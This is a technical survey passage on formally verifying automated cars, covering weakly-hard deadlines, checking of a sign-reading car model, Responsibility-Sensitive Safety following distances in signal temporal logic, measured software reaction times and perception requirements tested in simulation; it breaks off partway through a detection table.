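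### Deadlines that the car may sometimes miss

One late camera picture does little harm if the next arrives on time. Engineers call a timing requirement "weakly hard" if the system may miss it a limited number of times. Typically, the system must meet it at least m times in any k consecutive attempts. This lets designers choose cheaper or slower hardware than a strict worst-case analysis would require.

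Kang and Huang express this in PrCCSL, a probabilistic version of the Clock Constraint Specification Language. A "clock" in this language is a type of event, and each occurrence of the event is a tick. One clock can be defined by delaying another, and a small set of relations compares them. Two clocks may have to tick together, for instance, or never together, or one may have to stay ahead of the other. PrCCSL attaches a probability p to the relation:

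$$\Pr = \frac{m}{k} \geq p$$

Here k is the number of ticks in a run and m is the number of ticks that satisfy the relation. In one of their examples, an event ticks seven times in 30 steps, and the event it depends on also ticks on six of those occasions. The share is 6/7, or about 86%, which would fail the 95% threshold they use for the car.

Each run lasts 60,000 steps of 1 ms, or one minute, in which recognition should run 300 times. A 95% requirement lets it miss its schedule 15 times. Because m/k is a share of the whole run, all 15 misses can happen in a row, leaving the car without a timely reading for three seconds. Requiring 19 of any 20 consecutive attempts to be on time would keep the same average and rule out such a streak.

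The braking rule in PrCCSL is

$$\textit{startBrake} \prec_{0.95} (\textit{DetectStopSign}\ \text{delayed by 500 ms})$$

The relation ≺ requires the n-th start of braking to come before the n-th deadline. In its definition, k counts the ticks on the left, which are starts of braking, not stop signs. A car that never brakes therefore has k = 0 and no late brakings, so it passes. Because brakings and deadlines are paired by number, as in Readle's red-light formula, a car that ignores only the first sign counts as late at every later one and fails. Counting deadlines instead of brakings would at least catch the car that never stops.

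### Two ways to check the model

Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial tool, searches for a reachable state in which a requirement fails. Kang and Huang translate each PrCCSL relation into blocks that the tool can process. Each clock becomes a signal that is true or false in every 1 ms step, and a queue produces the delayed clocks by counting down. An observer keeps running totals of k and m. When k reaches a preset sample size, the observer compares m with p × k and enters a "valid" or "fail" state.

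The tool then tries to prove that the model never reaches "fail". If it can't, it returns a run that reaches "fail". Because the observer gives no verdict until k reaches the sample size, a car that never brakes cannot reach "fail" and passes the braking rule.

All 31 requirements came out valid. Checking took about 6 minutes for the requirement on the camera's period and more than 8 hours for the requirement that the car must not turn right in emergency mode. Kang and Huang describe the checking as "rather expensive".

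UPPAAL-SMC takes a different approach, statistical model checking. It simulates the model many times with random delays and events, counts the runs that satisfy a formula, and estimates a probability from the count. It can handle models that are too large to explore exhaustively, but its answer comes with a margin of error. A typical query is

$$\Pr[\leq 3000](\Box\, \varphi) \geq 0.95$$

which is true if at least 95% of runs, each up to 3,000 time units long, satisfy φ from beginning to end. This is stricter than a 95% share of ticks. In a 3-second run with 15 recognitions, each of which is late 5% of the time independently of the others, only 46% of runs would have no late recognition at all.

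Kang and colleagues report the estimated probability for most requirements as the interval [0.902, 1]. This is consistent with a few dozen runs without a failure, since the exact 95% interval after 36 successes in 36 runs starts just above 0.902. The interval doesn't rule out a car that breaks the rule in 9% of runs. The full-stop rule could also hardly fail with the settings used, because the runs were too short. The model's clocks measure milliseconds, so a run of 3,000 units ends after 3 seconds, before the 3,000 ms deadline can expire for any sign that the car recognises after the start.

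### Three cars and an energy budget

Kang, Huang and Mu (2018), in *Formal Analysis of Non-functional Properties for a Cooperative Automotive System*, extend the model to three cars that drive in a line and exchange their positions by radio. The leader reads the signs and the others follow. There are 50 requirements, which the researchers write as formulas before translating them for the two tools. The stop-sign rule for the leader, with times in milliseconds, is

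$$\Box\big((\textit{auto} \wedge \textit{constSpeed} \wedge \textit{signType} = 5) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,500]}\, \textit{stop}\big)$$

Type 5 is the stop sign. The researchers call the formula LTL, but its time bound makes it metric temporal logic in the usual terminology. The formula's last event is the controller entering its *stop* state and switching on the brake signal, so "start to brake" in this model means the decision to brake, before the car's speed changes. The formula applies only to a car at constant speed. *Model-based Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Vehicle System* (Kang, Mu and colleagues, 2018) covers the other cases for a single car, with separate rules for accelerating, decelerating and turning.

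For the whole line, all three cars must be standing within 5 seconds of the leader recognising the sign:

$$\Box\big((\textit{auto} \wedge \textit{signType} = 5) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,5000]}(\textit{static}_1 \wedge \textit{static}_2 \wedge \textit{static}_3)\big)$$

Three further requirements limit energy. Braking may use less than 30 kJ from the battery, one decision by the controller less than 30 J, and one exchange of messages less than 5 J. In temporal logic the braking limit is simply □(*BrakeEnergy* < 30,000). The model has to supply the number, and it does so with

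$$E = \int_0^t a\,v\;dt$$

where v is the speed and a is a coefficient that depends on what the car is doing. The coefficient is highest for braking. Since the integral of speed is distance, the braking energy is just the coefficient multiplied by the distance the car covers while it brakes. The researchers choose the coefficients themselves, so the result is only as good as that choice.

UPPAAL-SMC estimated the maximum braking energy at 7,944 ± 1,172 J over 100 runs. In one simulation that Kang and colleagues describe, the leader recognised a stop sign at 4.46 s, stood still at 4.84 s and used 18.33 kJ, more than twice the average but still within the limit. Stopping in 0.38 s at 8 m/s² is possible only from about 3 m/s (11 km/h), so the figure gives little indication of the energy a full-size car would need at road speed.

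The single-car study has an energy budget for recognition itself. The car is a small four-wheeled robot with an 1,800 mAh battery. Taking a picture may use 1–3 J, recognising the sign in it 1–5 J, and stopping up to 1,000 J. The robot takes a picture about every 700 ms, so using the full 8 J allowed for capture and recognition each time would average 11.4 W. At the same energy per picture, doubling the picture rate to react sooner would double the average power, even though each picture would still be within its budget.

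### What the checks found

The designers learned more from the rules that failed than from those that held. In the three-car model, both tools found violations of the rules requiring two neighbouring cars to be in the same lane soon after the car in front turns left. The counterexample showed that each follower started to turn when it detected that the car ahead had changed direction, not when it reached the place where that car had turned. One follower turned at position 184 and the next at 157, so they ended up on parallel lines. The researchers changed the model so that the leader records where it turns and sends the position to the others, after which both rules held.

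The corresponding rules for right turns had passed before the repair, even though the followers used the same method. The printed formula for right turns may explain why. It ends with a condition of the form "the second car has finished turning and the x positions agree, or the y positions agree". "And" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", so equal y positions are enough to satisfy the condition. Cars driving along the x axis in one lane have equal y positions as the turn begins, so the formula is already true at that point.

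The single-car model had a different failure. A car that recognises a stop sign during a left turn must bring all four wheels to a standstill. In the counterexample, the car recognised a left-turn sign at 3 s and a stop sign at 4 s. The right wheels were spinning faster because of the turn, and at 5 s the left wheels had stopped but the right wheels had not. Testing turns and stops separately would not have found this. Design models are best at finding problems of timing and coordination between components.

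### Recognition without a network

None of these models runs a neural network. In the single-car study, the recognition block looks for red areas in the image, extracts an outline and compares it with stored templates of eight signs. For UPPAAL-SMC, Kang and colleagues replace this image processing with a random choice that gives "go straight" with probability 0.3 and each of the other seven signs with probability 0.1. Kang and Huang use six signs, each with probability 0.167. Recognition is then modeled only as a delay of 100–150 ms followed by the output of a sign.

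The model assumes a running time for the network. Whether a real network keeps to it depends on the edge hardware and what else is running there, so measurements on actual driving software matter. The model also has no separate record of the sign on the road. It draws a sign at random and treats it as the one the car recognises, so the car cannot overlook a stop sign or mistake it for a speed limit. A missed sign would violate none of the braking rules, as with a monitor that relies on the car's own perception.

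The 2019 follow-up kept the sign-reading car and automated the translation into a checkable UPPAAL-SMC model. More recent work addresses the learned component. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) sorts the approaches into three groups. Some verify the network itself, together with a mathematical or learned model of the sensor. This works only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model. Others specify a contract for the network, such as a maximum output error, and prove that the system is safe as long as the network meets it. The proof gives no measure of safety when the network breaks the contract. A third group replaces the network with a probabilistic model of its errors.

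The third approach fits the sign-reading car best, because the car's recognition block is already a random choice. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build such a model from a real detector. It uses an interval Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of moving between states are known only to lie within a range. For example, a detector might see an obstacle with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97, and the checker calculates the probability of a collision using the least favourable value in that range. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their models err on the side of caution. They tested the method on automatic braking in the CARLA driving simulator, with the YOLO11 object detector in the loop.

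Such a range can hide large differences between situations. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* uses TaxiNet, a Boeing network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline, as a case study. TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, and a model of a sign-reading car would likewise need separate error rates for day and night. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the error bounds vary with the state of the system. Conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to set a bound that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability. For the car, the bound could be tight close to the sign and loose further away, where the sign fills only a few pixels.

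## Reaction time and the safe following distance

A car ahead can brake without warning, so the car behind has to leave enough room in advance. The room it needs grows with the time its computer takes to react. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that uses this reaction time to calculate a safe following distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law.

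No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because on a motorway with traffic on all sides it cannot stop other cars from steering into it. RSS therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes an accident and leaves room for reasonable mistakes by others. The simplest RSS rule is "Do not hit someone from behind".

### The distance, term by term

Suppose the rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume the worst behaviour they consider reasonable from both cars. The front car brakes at b_max until it stops. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_max during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

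In the ρ seconds before it brakes, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ². By then its speed has risen to u = v_r + a_max ρ, and from that speed it needs u²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car rolls forward by v_f²/(2b_max) while it brakes, which reduces the gap the rear car needs. Together this gives

$$d_{\min} = \max\Big(0,\ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{u^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big)$$

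where the maximum replaces a negative result with zero.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max, so once the cars' speeds are equal, the front car becomes slower than the rear car and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

The safe following distance allows for a car that accelerates towards danger before it responds. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the theory, Hasuo (2022) explains that the rule does not restrict what the car does during that time, and full acceleration is the worst it could do. A car whose planner does not yet have data on the braking ahead may well be carrying out an earlier plan to speed up.

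RSS also specifies a "proper response" for when the gap falls below d_min. For ρ seconds the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a_max. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period starts from a gap that was just sufficient and ends with a safe gap or a standstill, so the same argument applies to the next period.

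The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max or if the rear car ever takes longer than ρ to respond. The rear car cannot measure the other car's brakes, and a cautiously high guess for b_max increases the following distance. With an infinite b_max, the rear car would have to leave as much room behind a moving car as behind a stationary one, and traffic could not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

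### The rule in signal temporal logic

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated the proper response into STL. Let S be the statement that the gap exceeds d_min, and let a_r and a_f be the accelerations of the rear and front cars. The formula is

$$\Box\big((S \wedge \bigcirc\neg S) \rightarrow \bigcirc P\big)$$

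$$P = S\,R_{[0,\rho)}\,(a_r \leq a_{\max} \wedge a_f \geq -b_{\max})\ \wedge\ S\,R_{[\rho,\infty)}\,(a_r \leq -b_{\min} \wedge a_f \geq -b_{\max})$$

The premise is true at the last sample before the gap becomes too short. With the "release" operator R, φ R_I ψ requires ψ throughout the interval I, but the requirement ends once φ has become true. P therefore requires the rear car to limit its acceleration for ρ seconds and then brake, until the gap is safe again.

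P also requires the front car to brake no harder than b_max. If it brakes harder, the formula is false even if the rear car did everything right. The checking tool reports which inequality failed and when. An investigator needs this to tell which driver was at fault.

Most of the papers on formal driving rules surveyed in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) use only a condition that must hold at all times, such as a minimum clearance. The RSS formula is more lenient because it permits a short gap as long as the right response follows in time. *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) has a similar aim and presents a set of STL contracts that prevent collisions if all road users follow them.

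Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested their formulas on 29 recordings of real traffic, with an average of 48 cars each, from CommonRoad, a public library of road scenarios. They set ρ to 0.5 s, a_max to 5.5 m/s², b_min to 4 m/s² and b_max to 10 m/s². In one recording, a car changes lane and ends up about 20 m in front of another. At 5.9 s the gap is too short, and half a second later the rear car should be braking at 4 m/s² or more, but it never does. The formula's robustness is −7.00, and because the braking inequality is the one that fails, the rear car must have been accelerating at 3 m/s².

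Across all the recordings, 722 of the monitored trajectories, or 5.9%, broke a rule. The rule on following distance accounted for 220 of the violations, usually because the rear car did not brake hard enough. Nearly all the others came from RSS's rules on sideways distance. The formula applies only when two cars pass from safe to unsafe, so it holds vacuously for cars that are already too close when the recording begins. When the researchers added a rule for such pairs, the share of trajectories that broke a rule rose to 12.3%.

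These percentages depend heavily on the assumed reaction time. In one busy scenario, the same drives produced 90 violations with ρ set to 0.3 s, 204 at 0.5 s and 606 at 2 s. The finding that most drivers comply with RSS therefore holds only for drivers who react within about half a second.

This check ran offline on human drivers' trajectories and took 21 ms per trajectory on a laptop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since applied formal verification, refinement and testing to the RSS model, and a group in Ulm now evaluates the rules live in a test car, as described below.

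### Test scenarios for an ISO standard

The RSS distance can also define which moments in a test count as dangerous. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, organises safety tests of automated cars around scenarios with a specific source of risk. Its 24 scenarios for motorway traffic combine three kinds of road (main road, merge zone and departure zone) with two manoeuvres by the car under test (keeping or changing lane) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating).

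Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, wrote all 24 in STL by filling in one template:

$$\textit{initSafe} \wedge \textit{roadSector} \wedge \textit{initialCondition} \wedge \textit{behaviour}_{\text{test car}} \wedge \textit{behaviour}_{\text{other}}$$

Two parts of the template rely on RSS. *danger* means that the gap stays below the RSS distance, both lengthwise and sideways, for a set time t. *initSafe* means that the gap is sufficient for a set time at the start. For a dangerous cut-in, the last part of the template becomes

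$$\neg\textit{sameLane} \wedge \Diamond\big(\textit{danger} \wedge \Diamond_{[0,t]}(\textit{sameLane} \wedge \textit{ahead})\big)$$

In this scenario, the other vehicle starts outside the car's lane. Later there is danger, and within t seconds the other vehicle is in the lane and ahead of the car. Traffic rules mostly use "always", but a scenario describes something that happens once, so scenario formulas use "eventually" and "until". An engineer can search recorded traffic for stretches that satisfy these formulas, or have a test generator produce such stretches in simulation.

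Both RSS parts correct earlier mistakes. Without *initSafe*, recordings that began in danger trivially satisfied most of the formulas. An earlier, looser definition of danger also applied to cars too far apart to affect each other. The researchers discovered this with a tool that generates an example drive for any formula.

The study tested seven of the scenarios on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. It left out the others because the data has no merge or departure zones and its program could not handle the one main-road scenario with three cars. In 32,398 recorded pairs of cars, danger arose after a safe start. Formulas that closely followed the standard's wording matched 74.2% of these pairs. Many of the misses came from the standard's definition of deceleration, which counts a vehicle only if it is slower than the car under test. Once the formulas also included vehicles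 that were slowing down or speeding up, and had looser conditions on position, they matched 96.1%.

Although 96.1% of the RSS violations fit one of the scenarios, they were not necessarily dangerous, and many were probably ordinary driving. The formulas found 9,364 cut-ins, whereas Reimann and colleagues cite a search of the same data that counted only cases with less than 4 s to collision and found 144.

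The result also depends on the RSS parameters. Reimann and colleagues chose theirs to approximate a German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. At 17.9 m/s (40 mph, or 64 km/h), their values give a gap of 28.0 m. Those of Hekmatnejad and colleagues give 46.9 m, although their reaction time is shorter (0.5 s against 0.6 s). Most of the difference comes from b_min, which is 6 m/s² in the first set and 4 m/s² in the second.

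### How long a real system takes to react

Both groups picked a reaction time, but on a real car it has to be measured. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports measurements from a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving system from the stop-line tests. The vehicle's computer has an Intel Xeon E5-2667, a server processor, and 128 GB of memory. The average time from perception to decision was 521.91 ms. Passing messages between programs took 369.45 ms of that, or 71%, which leaves about 150 ms for computing.

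Autoware consists of many programs that exchange data through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a messaging framework common in robotics. For each message, the sender converts its data to a standard format and then to a stream of bytes, and the receiver turns the bytes back into something its algorithm can use. The test vehicle had seven cameras and a laser scanner that produced 115,200 points ten times a second, so the conversions took considerable time in total.

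He and Shi's replacement, Sensor-in-Memory (SIM), puts the data in memory that the sender and receivers share, already in the form the algorithms need. The sender fills one of two slots while the receivers read the other, then switches them. A slow receiver skips old frames instead of working through a queue, which suits braking, where the newest data matters most.

He and Shi report an average of 290.26 ms with SIM and an emergency braking distance 4.14 m shorter at 40 mph. The 4.14 m is the car's speed multiplied by the 232 ms saved, and most of that saving is a projection. In the vehicle, they switched only the module that works out the car's position to SIM, and its output rose from 7.5 to 9.5 updates a second. They estimated the saving for the other stages from the measured message times. They also tested SIM on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, but only for moving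 messages, and with much smaller ones than the vehicle's.

The reaction time in RSS is longer than either figure, because He and Shi started timing after the sensor had captured its data and stopped before the brakes acted. It also includes the wait for the next sensor reading, as it did for the sign-reading car. For the laser scanner, this wait is up to 100 ms.

Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026), in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, took measurements on a production car computer at Sony Honda Mobility. Its two main chips each have eight Arm Cortex-A78 processor cores, a neural-network accelerator and 24 GB of memory. From the camera shutter to the planner's output, the delay averaged 296 ms with a standard deviation of 15 ms, against a budget of 350 ms. A reaction time of about 0.3 s up to the planner's decision is therefore realistic on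 edge hardware, at least on average. (A network that takes smaller images would save more time, at some cost in accuracy.)

### From milliseconds to metres

Suppose two cars drive at 17.9 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The RSS formula gives these distances for He and Shi's two averages, rounded to 0.52 s and 0.29 s:

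| Part of the formula (metres) | ρ = 0.52 s | ρ = 0.29 s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction, at constant speed | 9.31 | 5.19 | 4.12 |
| Reaction, extra from accelerating | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Rear car's braking distance | 44.84 | 42.69 | 2.15 |
| Front car's braking distance | −20.03 | −20.03 | 0 |
| **Minimum gap** | **34.4** | **27.9** | **6.5** |

The faster computer shortens the gap by 6.5 m. Of this, the 4.12 m in the top row matches He and Shi's 4.14 m, apart from rounding. The other 2.3 m come from the assumption that the car may accelerate until it responds. A car that reacts later has longer to speed up, so it starts braking at 18.94 m/s instead of 18.48 m/s, and braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If a_max were zero, the saving would be exactly the speed multiplied by the reduction in reaction time.

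Each extra second of reaction time lengthens the gap by (v_r + a_max ρ)(1 + a_max/b_min) metres. In this example, an extra tenth of a second adds about 2.8 m, compared with 1.8 m at constant speed. But even a car that reacted instantly would need a gap of 20.0 m, because the formula assumes that the front car can brake twice as hard. Faster computing can reduce only the remaining 14.4 m.

### Why one worst-case time is not enough

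The proof behind RSS needs a reaction time that the car never exceeds, which an average can't provide. He and Shi also list the slower passes through the Autoware system, and the gap for these is much longer:

| Delay on the Autoware vehicle | ρ (s) | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.52 | 34.4 |
| 95% of passes are faster | 0.79 | 42.1 |
| 99% of passes are faster | 1.04 | 49.5 |
| Slowest pass measured | 1.42 | 61.1 |

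Even with SIM's largest projected saving, 318 ms, the slowest pass would still take 1.1 s and need a gap of 51 m. Slower passes are probably possible, because the runs lasted only ten minutes each.

The traditional solution is to calculate a worst-case execution time for each program and plan for that. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that this doesn't work for automated driving. Scenes with more objects and denser laser data take longer to process. Programs also compete for the processor, the graphics processor (GPU) and memory, so the time needed for the same scene can vary from one run to the next. A limit that covered every combination of scene and competing programs would be too high to be useful, while the slowest measured time plus a safety margin may still be too low.

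Delays also arise between the programs. In the version of Autoware that Yano and Azumi describe, a 100 ms timer drives object detection and tracking, and a 30 ms timer drives control. Data has to wait until the next program's timer goes off. The car can react too late even if every program meets its own deadline, so the time limit has to cover the whole chain of programs.

Engineers measure such a chain by its reaction time and its data age. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) defines maximum reaction time as the time until the system has fully processed an external cause, and maximum data age as the age of the data used for an actuation. *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency* (2023) describes data age as the longest time that a sensor event influences the system.

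Suppose a sensor delivers a picture every 100 ms to a chain of programs that needs 300 ms to turn each picture into a brake command. If a car ahead brakes just after a picture is taken, the system waits 100 ms for the next picture and 300 ms for the command, so the maximum reaction time is 400 ms. The maximum age of the data behind a command is also 400 ms, because the command from the picture at time 0 arrives at 300 ms and stays in force until the next command arrives at 400 ms. According to *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, recent work has shown that the two maxima are equal in general. A common upper limit for both is the sum, over all programs in the chain, of the time between each program's runs and its longest response time.

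Old data causes a subtler problem for a formula with a deadline. In RSS, the ρ seconds begin when the gap becomes too short. If a program in the car starts timing only when the perception system reports the short gap, the car can respond later than ρ by up to the perception delay, and the safety proof no longer applies.

Data from different sensors can also come from different moments. If a laser scan is 100 ms older than a camera image and the gap to the car ahead is closing at 10 m/s, the two measured distances to that car differ by a metre. Yano and Azumi list a limit on this time difference as a separate requirement, alongside the limit on total delay. Saito and colleagues handle it by attaching the camera's exposure time to the data at every step. Their main chain combines only results with the same exposure time, and the system estimates where objects from slower sensors would be at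 that time by assuming constant speed. An earlier version of their system waited for all inputs at fixed 100 ms intervals, so one late input could add a full interval to the delay.

The new design needs the cameras and laser scanner to be synchronized. In a test without synchronization, downstream programs overran their allotted time or stopped before finishing. Saito and colleagues measured their timings in steady, defined scenes and give no guaranteed upper limit on them.

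### A deadline that the car meets most of the time

Yano and Azumi conclude that nobody can rule out rare missed deadlines. They recommend stating timing as a probability, for example with a curve that gives an upper limit on the chance that a program runs longer than any given duration. An engineer can then choose a deadline that the program is unlikely enough to miss to meet the safety target.

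Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) do something similar with RSS in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. Their test car in Ulm can send its path planning to a nearby server over 5G, which reduces computing in the car but takes longer. They measured reaction time by making an object appear in front of a simulated car 500 times and timing the car's response. They used the 99th percentile, which was 0.319 s with planning on board and 0.450 s with planning on the server.

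The car runs the RSS check with whichever reaction time applies. At the speeds and braking rates of the worked example, it needs a gap of 32.4 m while the server does the planning. It can keep using the server at a shorter gap if the on-board planner is already running at a low rate, because switching back then takes 0.054 s. The gap must then be safe for a reaction time of 0.319 + 0.054 = 0.373 s, which requires 30.2 m. Between 30.2 m and 32.4 m, the car gets the on-board planner ready, and below 30.2 m it switches and brakes. In eight drives on public roads, the gap fell into the intermediate range and recovered without a switch seven times. Four times it shrank too suddenly for the car to prepare.

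Dehler and colleagues acknowledge that a car making ten decisions a second will exceed the 99% value about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next decision begins 0.1 s later and is very likely to be on time. If the car relies on that next decision, its reaction takes up to 0.419 s instead of 0.319 s, so the RSS gap should be calculated with the longer time, which adds 2.8 m in the worked example. Their reasoning also depends on late decisions being independent of each other, in which case two in a row would occur about once every 17 minutes. Late decisions probably come in groups, though, because a crowded scene slows every decision.

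A bounded-response formula in STL is false as soon as one response is late, so a car that responds in time in 99% of cases will almost certainly violate it over a year of driving. How safe the car is depends on how often a late response matters. Suppose, for illustration, that once in 1,000 hours the car ahead brakes at its limit while the gap is at the minimum. If 1% of responses are late, the car loses its RSS guarantee once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at 10⁻⁶ per hour and aim for 10⁻⁹.

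Losing the guarantee does not necessarily mean a crash. Suppose a car follows at 34.4 m, the gap for the average Autoware delay, but needs 1.04 s to respond. If everything else is also as bad as RSS allows, it hits the stationary car ahead at about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. If instead it holds its speed until it responds and then brakes as hard as the front car, a gap of 18.6 m is enough to avoid a collision. The assumptions about acceleration and braking contain a margin that often, but not reliably, makes up for a late response.

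The 99% also depends on which situations it averages over. If dense traffic makes up a twentieth of all driving, and a fifth of the responses in dense traffic are late while all others are on time, the overall figure is 99%. Dense traffic is also where cars follow closely and brake suddenly. Yano and Azumi therefore want to state the part of the running time that the scene determines as a function of the scene, rather than include it in the probability. STL's time limits are fixed numbers, so this could be done with a separate deadline for each range of object counts.

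For the misses that remain, the car needs a fallback. In Autoware this is the minimal-risk manoeuvre, an emergency stop in which the car estimates its position from its own motion. Copies of the software it needs run on the main computer and on a second one. A deadline with a fallback could look like this:

$$\Box\big(\textit{unsafe} \rightarrow (\Diamond_{[0,\rho_1]}\,\textit{brake}\ \vee\ \Diamond_{[0,\rho_2]}\,\textit{emergencyStop})\big)$$

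Here ρ₂ is longer than ρ₁. The car may occasionally miss ρ₁, but it must always meet ρ₂ when it does, so the safe gap has to be calculated with ρ₂. To make sure the car meets ρ₂, Yano and Azumi require the emergency stop to have the highest priority on the computer. With ρ₂ at 0.6 s, the gap in the worked example is 36.7 m, no matter how slow the normal chain sometimes is.

It is hard to decide when to trigger the emergency stop. If the car waits until the deadline has passed, it may not have time to stop safely, and if it triggers the stop too early, it will stop for no reason. Recent methods check partway through a computation whether it is running late. If an emergency stop takes 0.1 s to begin and ρ₂ is 0.6 s, the car must trigger the stop by 0.5 s if the computation has not finished. He and Shi's Autoware vehicle would stop frequently, because its average pass takes 0.52 s. On the Sony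 Honda computer, 0.5 s is well beyond the 0.35 s budget, so the stop should rarely trigger under the measured conditions.

The emergency stop must brake no harder than b_max, because a following car that obeys RSS has left room only for braking up to that rate. A harder stop could cause a rear-end collision. The trigger responds only to late results, so it gives no protection when the network finishes on time but fails to detect the car in front.

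## Requirements on what the perception system detects, and when

Because limits on computing time don't cover missed objects, the engineer also needs requirements on detection. Tuncali and colleagues wrote five requirements in STL for a simulated car:

| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R1 | The car does not collide with any object. |
| R2 | A sensor detects a visible object within a set time. |
| R3 | A sensor does not misjudge an object's position by too much for too long. |
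| R4 | A sensor fault does not lead to a collision shortly afterwards. |
| R5 | The car does not brake hard without need, or on and off in quick succession. |

For a given object, let W be true while the object is physically visible to the sensor, and D while the sensor detects it. R2 is then

$$\Box\big((W \wedge \neg D) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,t_1]}(D \vee \neg W)\big)$$

Whenever an object is visible but undetected, the sensor must detect it within t₁ seconds, unless the object goes out of view first. This amounts to a limit on the length of any single miss. R3 has the same form, but an object also counts as missed if the error in its position is above a threshold. With *poor* for "undetected or badly misplaced" and *coll* for a collision, R4 is

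$$\Box\,\neg\big(\Box_{[0,t_1]}(\neg\textit{coll} \wedge W \wedge \textit{poor}) \wedge \Diamond_{(t_1,t_2]}\,\textit{coll}\big)$$

The formula forbids t₁ seconds of poor detection followed by a collision before t₂. A violation means that the collision came soon after the sensor fault, but the fault may not have caused it.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Tuncali and colleagues tested the car in Webots, an open-source robot simulator that also supplied the true positions needed to evaluate W and the position error. SqueezeDet, a small neural network, detected objects in the camera images. The planner and controller were deliberately simple because the study was about the test method, so the failure rates are weak evidence about any production car. SqueezeDet is also long outdated.

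In the first scenario, a pedestrian walks out in front of a parked car. Thirteen settings vary, including the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the model of the parked car, and the colours of the car and clothing. With five car models and just two values for each of the other settings, trying every combination would take 20,480 simulations. The researchers instead used a covering array, a list of 195 tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings. For the four settings they considered most critical, it includes every combination of any three.

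Combinations matter because the network's errors depended on them. It detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were both white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car and missed the pedestrian.

For each requirement, the researchers then ran up to 300 more simulations, starting from the tests that had come closest to failing. They used simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and accepts fewer changes for the worse as it goes on.

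| Requirement | Violations in the 195 tests | Further violations from the search |
|---|---|---|
| R1, no collision | 67 | 5 |
| R2, detection in time | 65 | 8 |
| R4, no collision after a sensor fault | 67 | 12 |

Every violation of R4 includes a collision and so also violates R1. Because both counts are equal, the same 67 tests failed both requirements, and every collision in the 195 tests followed a period of poor detection. If t₁ was the same in R2 and R4, then in at least two of these tests the network detected the object for some of that period but misplaced it.

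R4 also helps filter out unavoidable collisions, from which the designers learn nothing. In the second scenario, the car turns left at a junction while an oncoming car runs a red light. The researchers searched for violations of R4 instead of collisions alone, and found a violation after 58 simulations. The perception system had misjudged the oncoming car's position, so the planner predicted no collision until it was too late to brake.

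The third scenario, in which two cars turn left past each other, tested R5 and took 232 simulations and almost ten hours. R5 forbids three brake releases with less than half a second between consecutive releases. The car broke this rule by releasing its brakes at 5.46, 5.6 and 5.85 seconds. The car never came close enough to the other one to need to brake hard.

### Objects that come and go

Each of these formulas is about one object, so the engineer writes a copy for every object in the scene. This works in simulation, where the engineer knows which objects are present. But a real perception system outputs a list whose length changes from frame to frame, and the same list entry may refer to different objects in different frames.

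Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, give an example from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. They ran SqueezeDet on six consecutive images and attached an identifier to each detected object. These are the first three images, 0.04 s apart, with the left and right edges of each box in pixels:

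| Frame | Detected objects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1: car (58–220); 2: cyclist (479–690); 3: pedestrian (522–632); 4: pedestrian (861–954) |
| 1 | 1: car (61–217); 2: cyclist (493–699); 3: pedestrian (877–972) |
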